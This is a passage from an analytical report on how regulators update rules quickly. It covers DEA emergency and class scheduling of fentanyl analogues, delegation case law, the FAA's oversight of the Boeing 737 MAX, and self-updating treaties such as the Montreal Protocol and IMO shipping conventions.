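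The American Kratom Association told Cara that it was "absolutely supportive" of banning the synthetic products. Its members sell the natural leaf, so the ban removes their competitors. But 7-OH appears to be more dangerous than the leaf, and the association probably would not have had to sue over the August order if it had captured the agency.

### Fentanyl as a class

Fentanyl is an opioid roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. It is a legal medicine in Schedule II, but illegal fentanyl now causes most American overdose deaths. From 2015 the DEA temporarily banned new variants a few at a time, and chemists kept replacing them. In December 2017 it gave notice that it would temporarily ban the whole family. The ban took effect on February 6, 2018, 39 days after the notice. It covered any molecule that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless another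 schedule already listed it. This included thousands of chemicals, most of which nobody had made.

The ban could last three years at most, and the DEA had no realistic way to make it permanent. The permanent procedure requires evidence about a drug's effects and potential for abuse, which did not exist for most of the class. The agency could complete the procedure only for individual drugs. In December 2024 it was still extending the temporary status of seven of them, according to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024). It placed those seven in Schedule I permanently in September 2025.

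Congress does not have to make these findings when it bans a drug by statute. It extended the class ban at least nine times between February 2020 and March 2025. Several extensions were short clauses in spending bills, and some lasted only a few weeks. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent, after votes of 84 to 16 in the Senate and 321 to 104 in the House. So elected legislators eventually took responsibility for the ban, though for most of seven years they mainly put off the decision.

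There is good evidence that fewer new variants appeared. GAO reported in 2021 that police laboratories recorded about 7,000 encounters with substances in the class in 2016 and 2017, and fewer than 800 in the following two years. China, where much of the supply came from, banned fentanyl variants as a class in May 2019, so the American order was not the only cause of the decline.

Although there were fewer variants, deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to almost 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. Most of these deaths involved ordinary fentanyl, which the class ban did not cover, so neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence of the ban's effect.

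Prosecutors seldom needed the ban in its early years. The Justice Department could point GAO to only eight cases that had relied on it by the end of 2020. Prosecutors already had a 1986 law against chemicals "substantially similar" to a banned drug, but that law requires them to prove the similarity to a jury in each case. Supporters of the class ban argue that it deters chemists because prosecutors no longer have to prove similarity. Civil rights groups worried about longer sentences, and the HALT Fentanyl Act confirmed a ten-year minimum for trafficking 100 grams of a mixture containing any substance in the class, even one that turns out to be harmless.

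Researchers objected specifically that a class ban puts substances in Schedule I before anyone has studied them. When government scientists tested a few dozen of the banned substances, some had little or no opioid effect, and at least one seemed to block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. The Biden administration proposed a quick way to remove harmless substances from the schedule, but Congress left it out of the final law. The law did simplify registration for scientists who work with Schedule I drugs, which partly answers the objection.

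Chemists also moved on to other families of drugs. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* dates the arrival of nitazenes, opioids that a Swiss company first made in the 1950s, to 2019, the year after the fentanyl class ban. The DEA temporarily banned eight of them between August 2020 and April 2022, two more in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024), and another seven in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025). In 2026 it moved against cychlorphine, another new opioid. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the fentanyl ban pushed some chemists toward nitazenes, which the DEA then banned a few at a time.

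### How far Congress can delegate

The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and courts have long held that Congress may not hand them to anyone else. But Congress can let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for lacking one, both times in 1935.

The power to ban drugs temporarily raised a hard legal question because the DEA can use it to create crimes. In 1987 the DEA temporarily banned a stimulant called Euphoria, and its agents later found a laboratory for making it in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The Toubys received prison terms of 42 and 27 months, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Touby*. They argued that only Congress could have made their conduct a crime.

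In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the DEA's power to impose temporary bans. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the "imminent hazard" standard was plainly an intelligible principle. Even if criminal law required more guidance, Congress had provided it by requiring the DEA to consider specific factors, notify HHS and publish a notice. The bar on judicial review only postponed direct challenges until the DEA finished the procedure for a permanent ban, and defendants could still challenge a temporary ban at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that defendants' ability to do so was essential to the result.

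Some of those restraints are weaker today. In 1991 the postponement could last up to 18 months, and Congress has since doubled that limit. O'Connor also counted the requirement to find that a drug has no accepted medical use as a limit on the agency. In its August 2026 order, the DEA wrote that the temporary power does not require it to consider medical use, although it did so anyway. The Court's ruling also concerned a ban on one known drug, not thousands of unknown ones.

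The Court took an equally generous view of delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough money from telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, without setting a rate or a maximum. A conservative advocacy group argued that this gave away the power to tax. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the word "sufficient" in the statute barred the FCC from collecting either less or more than the program needed. Three justices dissented, including Gorsuch, who has long wanted tighter limits on delegation.

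For now, Congress can safely give an agency a standing power to update technical rules, even rules that carry prison sentences, if the law states the power's purpose and limits. The three dissenters would need two more votes to change that.

### Old statutes and new technology

An agency without such a power may try to fit a new technology into the wording of an old law. For forty years this was fairly easy, because under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider an agency's expertise, but they don't have to defer to it.

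Internet regulation shows how the change from *Chevron* to *Loper Bright* affects agencies. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service" far more strictly than an "information service", and Congress wrote those definitions in 1996, when most internet users had dial-up. The FCC put broadband in the strict category in 2015, took it out in 2017 and put it back in 2024, as control of the White House changed. Under *Chevron*, an appeals court upheld the first two decisions. In January 2025 a different appeals court, applying *Loper Bright*, ruled that broadband is an information service and struck down the 2024 rule. That ended the reversals, but a future FCC probably cannot change course without a new law. Two months later a Texas judge used *Loper Bright* to strike down the FDA's rule on laboratory-made tests, finding that a test a hospital performs is a service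 and not a medical "device".

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of vast economic or political importance. It ruled that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA shift the country's power plants away from coal. A regulator that tried to license frontier models under a general consumer protection law would probably face the same objection.

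*Loper Bright* constrains an agency much less when Congress has expressly told it to use its judgment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some statutes give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or decide what is "appropriate", and that a court should then check only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The DEA has such discretion when it adds a molecule to Schedule I, and nobody disputes that Congress meant it to ban drugs that did not exist in 1984.

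## Aircraft safety orders and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation, approves the designs of civil aircraft and oversees their safety in service. It can issue an order within hours that requires airlines to repair or ground an aircraft. It also lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking of new designs. In 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency order nine days after the first crash, but it did not remove the fault behind the crash.

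### Orders for aircraft in service

An airworthiness directive is a rule requiring the owners of a particular aircraft model to inspect it, repair it or fly it differently. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. The FAA issues several hundred directives a year, many for routine problems such as cracked parts.

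The FAA usually proposes a directive and takes comments before issuing it, as it does for other rules. If a danger is too urgent to wait for comments, the FAA relies on the good cause exception and invites them afterwards. In the most urgent cases it sends an emergency directive straight to aircraft owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it, and publishes it in the Federal Register later. Engineers often learn more about a fault after the first directive, and the FAA then issues another to replace it.

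### Certification by a company's own staff

Before a new model can carry passengers, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules, which involves thousands of tests and calculations. American regulators have delegated some of this work since the 1920s. For decades they appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to act for them. In 2005 the FAA created organization designation authorization, which lets a manufacturer run a whole unit to do this work and choose its members. When Boeing's unit was working on the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 40 staff.

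The people who represent the FAA at Boeing are employees of the company they check, unlike the private auditors that some AI laws require. Boeing surveyed them in 2016. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

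### How the software passed

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It took a design from the 1960s and fitted larger engines in a different position. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

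Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA accepted this description.

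In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. That June, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked what a faulty sensor reading would do. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately,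 and the representative did not pass the concern on to the FAA.

A 2020 investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the changes to MCAS but the engineers responsible for certification had not, according to Courthouse News. The FAA had reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The FAA's certification engineers did not study the system in detail until after the Lion Air crash.

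In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

### The emergency directive

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it. The aircraft had had the same problem the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

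In an emergency directive on November 7, the FAA warned that a false sensor reading could cause the plane to push its nose down repeatedly. It told airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals directing pilots to an existing checklist for a stabilizer that moves on its own. One step on the checklist was to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer.

This was fast, but the directive did not change the software or require a second sensor. Safety still depended on the pilots recognizing the fault within seconds, amid several other alarms. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. An FAA representative at the company had agreed to the delay, but the airlines and the FAA itself did not hear about the problem until after the crash.

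The directive did not mention MCAS either. FAA staff had named it in a draft, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force and an expert on how people work with machines, disagreed. She said the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not clearly point to MCAS and required no training on it. She also said an MCAS failure looked significantly different from the fault that the checklist described. Most MAX pilots first learned that MCAS existed when Boeing explained it to airlines on November 10, after many airlines had asked for information.

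### An estimate of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if MCAS was left unchanged, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Boeing aimed to finish the redesign by April 12, 2019, according to Insurance Journal, and the FAA expected a fix by July.

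The decision was more defensible than the figure of 15 crashes makes it look, because that figure covered the whole life of a much larger fleet. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the rate was about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. The few hundred aircraft in service would fly about 200 aircraft-years before July, so the implied chance of another crash by then was roughly 2 percent. Many regulators would accept a risk of that size for a few months, although it was extremely high by the standards of modern airliners.

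For this calculation, the staff assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction. If they had assumed one in ten, they would have calculated about a 20 percent chance of a crash before July. They had good reason to doubt the one-in-100 figure, because one of the two Lion Air crews to face the problem had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. The FAA apparently did not know that a Boeing test pilot had also reacted too slowly.

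The estimate also seems not to have reached everyone who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details. The FAA refused to tell the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure which of its senior leaders had known about the estimate. By March 2019, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

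### Grounding and return

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Another false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The pilots cut power to the stabilizer, as the checklist required, but at high speed they could not move it back by hand. Flight data indicates that they then restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

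The FAA told other countries on March 11 that the MAX could keep flying. By the next day, China, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had grounded it. Foreign regulators normally follow the country that certified an aircraft, so the groundings showed an unusual loss of confidence in the FAA. On the evening of March 12, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

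The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that indicated the wing flaps were up, a condition for MCAS to activate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA did so by emergency order at 3 p.m.

In November 2018, Boeing told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) reports that regulators and review panels identified seven safety issues behind the two accidents, and that Boeing submitted a new software design that used both flight control computers at once. The rewritten MCAS compares the two sensors, activates only once each time both show the nose too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back. The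 FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had worked hard to avoid. In August 2020, it published the design changes as a proposed directive, then took comments and lifted the grounding on November 18.

### Speed, information and independence

The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, in March 2019, and nobody died because of that delay. The far more harmful delay was the four months between the November 2018 directive and that crash, when the agency already had the legal power to ground the fleet. A faster procedure would not have helped, because officials thought they had done enough.

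They thought so partly because they had poor information. The DOT Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, was the second of two reports on how the FAA certified the MAX. According to AVweb, the auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance, particularly on new technology in an old model, had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the auditors thought much work remained.

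The finding that Boeing and the FAA followed established processes does them little credit. The FAA's February 2019 draft review of MCAS also found no violation. Boeing told congressional investigators that it had not been required to share the documents recording the test pilot's slow response. If a company can follow the rules and still withhold such a result from its regulator, the rules need changing.

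The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and blamed regulatory capture. It found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own safety experts at Boeing's request, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. Bahrami had left the FAA in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing, and returned in 2017 to run aviation safety.

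The best evidence of capture is that experts were overruled. Bahrami's career is weaker evidence, because he was away from the FAA for most of the MAX's certification and had no part in approving it. The decision to keep the MAX flying can also be explained without corruption. Bahrami defended it by saying that pilots are part of the system, which was also Boeing's view. Officials who have relied on a company's engineers for years can come to share the company's assumptions without being pressured.

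### The case for delegation and the 2020 law

Manufacturers argue that their own engineers understand a new aircraft better than anyone the government could hire. Elwell told senators in March 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. GAO had estimated in 2004 that private designees carried out more than 90 percent of the agency's certification activities. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation worked well and should continue.

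The safety record supports delegating certification work to manufacturers. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled flight by a major US airline, and manufacturers' employees had done much of the certification work on those aircraft. This is a good argument for delegating routine checks of familiar equipment, but a much weaker one for delegating the approval of a new system that could take control away from the pilots, especially when the company stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the regulator looked closely.

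Congress drew roughly this distinction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which it passed with support from both parties in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the people who act for it inside a company, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. Before it delegates decisions on a critical new feature, the agency must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

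The law also set a deadline of two years, after which the FAA could not certify airliners without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from this requirement, arguing that it would be impractical and expensive. In December 2022, when Boeing was about to miss the deadline for two more versions of the MAX, Congress waived it and required other safety improvements across the fleet instead. The FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, in October 2026, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* (Holloway, 2026).

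### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded the 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. The agency approved an inspection procedure on January 24, and the aircraft began returning to service within days.

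The FAA grounded these aircraft within a day, using the same kind of directive it had issued in 2018, when it let the MAX keep flying. The earlier failure had probably made officials less willing to wait, but the decision was also easier because they could see the hole, they knew which aircraft had the same panel, and mechanics could check each one in hours. The 2018 decision had required officials to understand hidden software and predict how pilots would react to it.

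Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. By the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

### What the FAA took back

After the two crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. The certificate is the last check before delivery and confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew the same authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing's internal unit kept much of the other work the FAA had delegated to it.

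The FAA's decision to issue every MAX certificate itself was a visible penalty for Boeing, but it did not address the flaw in MCAS. A final check on each aircraft can find one that was badly built, but the MCAS flaw was in a design that the FAA had approved. The FAA's check also did not catch the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft, which Boeing delivered in late 2023, because a cabin wall panel hid the place where the bolts should have been.

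The FAA began to return the authority on September 29, 2025, issuing certificates in alternate weeks with Boeing. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends, and check that employees could report problems without fear of retribution. The door-plug accident suggests this is a better use of their time, since an inspector on the factory floor might notice a missing bolt before a wall covers it.

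On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all its MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had made comparable findings over the previous eight months. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's staff were checking aircraft properly while the FAA was comparing their work with its own every other week, but weaker evidence of how they will behave now that the comparison has ended. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. Boeing's wider authorization, which the FAA renewed for only three years in 2025, will expire in mid-2028 unless the agency renews it again.

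## Treaties that update themselves: ozone and shipping

When the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying in March 2019, other countries could ground it on their own. But no country can protect itself alone from gases that damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, and a coastal state has little power over foreign ships on the open sea. Governments deal with such problems through treaties, which are usually even harder to change than statutes.

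Two treaty systems have faster ways to change their rules. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, can tighten limits on the chemicals it covers through a decision that binds all of them within months. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, governments can adopt technical amendments that take effect unless enough states object.

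### Why amendments are slow

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. After negotiators agree on an amendment, each government normally has to accept it formally, and many need their legislature's approval first. The amendment takes effect once a set number of governments have accepted it, and it usually binds only those governments.

Requiring governments to explicitly accept each amendment can keep a treaty from being updated, as happened in shipping. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for things like fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. As more countries joined, an amendment came to need more acceptances than the convention itself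 had needed to enter into force. Most governments probably didn't object to the amendments, but failing to respond had the same effect as rejecting them.

### Adjusting the limits on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The negotiators expected to learn more, so they included a procedure for revising the limits on CFCs.

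Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties "adjust" how much of a listed substance countries may produce or consume, and by when. The treaty's secretariat must send the parties the proposal at least six months before the meeting at which it will be considered. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, unless they choose another date, and binds every party, including any that voted against it. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the whole treaty, which takes a year's notice.

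The original voting rule, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the listed chemicals, which gave the industrial countries a veto. An amendment adopted in London in 1990 replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities, so rich and poor countries can now each block the other. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

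They used this power twice in the first five years. The table gives the limits for developed countries on the five CFCs that the original treaty covered, as a share of each country's 1986 level. The 1990 figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990).

| Agreement | Limits on CFCs | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | January 1, 1989 |
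| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | March 7, 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 22, 1993 |

As first written in 1987, the treaty would never have ended the use of CFCs. By 1992, governments had agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 1996, with a later deadline for developing countries.

The London adjustments took eight months to become binding and the Copenhagen ones took ten, because the six-month waiting period starts only when the UN sends out its notification. An adjustment also requires six months' notice before the meeting, so it takes at least a year from proposal to legal force. That is close to the median time for a major US rule in the Cato Institute's sample, but an adjustment binds countries on every continent.

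The procedure contributed to this speed, but the politics were also unusually favorable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it had substitutes to sell. The parties adopted the London Amendment at the same meeting as the London adjustments, but the amendment added new chemicals and a fund for developing countries, so it needed ratification. It entered into force in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments took effect, and by the end of July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Since the same delegates had approved both texts, most of the difference must come from the need to ratify.

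Adjustments can also loosen a rule. In 2018 the parties let countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs, a milder family of ozone-depleting chemicals, for a few purposes such as servicing old fire protection equipment.

### A new chemical needs a new ratification

The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a chemical to the treaty. A sentence in the 1987 text seemed to let them add one by a two-thirds vote, but the London Amendment deleted that sentence. Governments have added chemicals by ratified amendment ever since.

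This mattered for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows that the parties discussed HFCs for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work toward an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on October 15, 2016, and it entered into force on January 1, 2019. The US Senate approved it in September 2022. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026, ten years after its adoption. By contrast, the Copenhagen adjustments had bound every party in ten months.

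The delay has done less harm than these dates suggest. Some countries cut HFCs before they ratified, including the United States, where Congress ordered a reduction in December 2020. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Asking governments to consent again is also defensible. A country that agreed to protect the ozone layer had not agreed to limit chemicals that do not deplete it, and air conditioning matters far more to some countries than to others.

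### Who tells the parties that the limits are wrong

The parties may adjust the limits only on the basis of expert assessments. Article 6 requires them to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. Three panels now assess the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics.

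The science panel's first report, in 1989, found that even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century. That finding made the limits hard to defend at the London meeting.

The technology panel advises on whether substitutes work and what they cost. Many of its members have come from companies that made or used the chemicals, which creates a risk of capture. But those companies also knew things that governments did not. Engineers from the electronics industry, for example, worked out how to clean circuit boards without CFCs and shared their methods with other firms. The panels can only advise, and their reports are public, which makes a slanted report easier to challenge.

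### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It also destroys ozone. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and a 1997 adjustment required developed countries to stop using it by January 2005. The parties allowed exemptions for "critical uses", where growers had no workable alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. Each government submits its growers' requests, a committee of the technology panel reviews them, and the parties decide.

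American growers said they were not ready. The United States asked for so much that the parties could not agree at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold a special one in March 2004. They allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, or 35 percent of what it had used in 1991. Up to 7,659 tons could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

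Growers had known about the deadline for seven years and still won a large concession. But the exemptions shrank as alternatives improved, and the last US allowance, for 2016, was about 235 tons. Annual review made this possible because growers had to justify their requests again each year. A permanent exemption might well still be in force. The treaty entirely exempts methyl bromide used to treat traded goods against pests, without any such review, and that use still accounts for thousands of tons a year.

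### NRDC v. EPA

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that it had let companies make too much methyl bromide for 2005. The parties had decided that countries should allow new production only where existing stocks were not enough, and American companies held large stocks. The NRDC argued that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the law.

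In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA. Judge Raymond Randolph called the decisions "side agreements" that the parties had reached after the United States ratified the treaty. If they were law in American courts, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other countries help amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. This was a stronger version of the objection to delegation that the Toubys had raised against the DEA. The court avoided the constitutional question by concluding that Congress had not meant to make such decisions enforceable. They were political commitments, and if the United States broke them, other governments would have to object through diplomacy.

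The case did not concern an adjustment, which the treaty expressly makes binding. The Clean Air Act of 1990 requires the EPA to write a faster schedule whenever the parties adopt one, and the EPA does so through notice and comment. It finished its rule for the 1996 CFC deadline in December 1993, about a year after the Copenhagen meeting and weeks before the first of the tighter limits took effect.

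This arrangement is slower than letting the parties' decisions apply directly, but it lets Americans comment on the rule and sue the agency that issues it. It also lets a hostile administration delay carrying out the decisions. A future treaty that let an international body revise technical rules would probably need a similar instruction from Congress before US courts would enforce the revisions.

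### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The parties report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals to the secretariat each year. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, was close to zero everywhere. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was making it again. The amount in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year, or 25 percent, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

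That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam companies. Eighteen admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected thousands of companies, closed illegal production sites and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

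The ban already covered CFC-11, so the parties did not need a new rule. The violation went undiscovered for about six years, but most of it ended little more than a year after it was found. Official reports had missed it, and the treaty has no inspectors who can enter factories. Scientists caught it because they measured the air themselves and had stations downwind of the source. Large parts of the world have no such stations, and nobody has established where the rest of the increase in emissions came from.

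### Shipping: silence counts as consent

After the SOLAS amendments failed, IMO's members reversed the default. Under "tacit acceptance", which they have used since the 1970s, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand.

The exact rules vary by treaty. Most technical amendments to the 1974 SOLAS convention count as accepted after two years unless more than one-third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. IMO's safety committee can shorten this period to one year. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The amendment then counts as accepted after at least ten months unless one-third of the parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage, object. According to IMO, it enters into force six months later for every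 party that has not formally objected, so the process takes at least 16 months in all.

Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, whereas those adopted from 1966 to 1973 never entered into force. Governments deliberately allow longer for some amendments. SOLAS amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect in January 2020, because governments had agreed to bring most changes into force together every four years so that shipbuilders could plan.

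Tacit acceptance can also bring a rule into force when some governments oppose it. In July 2011 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted energy efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, with China and Saudi Arabia among those opposed. Five opponents were far too few to block the standards, which took effect in January 2013.

The democratic weakness is that a country can be bound by a rule because its government overlooked it or its legislature never discussed it. Governments agreed to this in advance, and each may object for itself. In shipping, though, an objection achieves little, because other countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports and hold them to the rules.

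### The climate rules of 2025

In April 2025 the same committee approved the draft of a much more ambitious measure, the Net-Zero Framework. It would have applied to oceangoing ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Each ship would have had to use gradually cleaner fuel or pay for its excess emissions, with most of the money going to a new fund that would reward clean ships and help poorer countries. The vote was 63 to 16, but many states abstained and the United States stayed away.

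The committee planned to adopt the framework at a special session that October, so that it could enter into force by tacit acceptance in 2027. The Trump administration campaigned against it and threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions.

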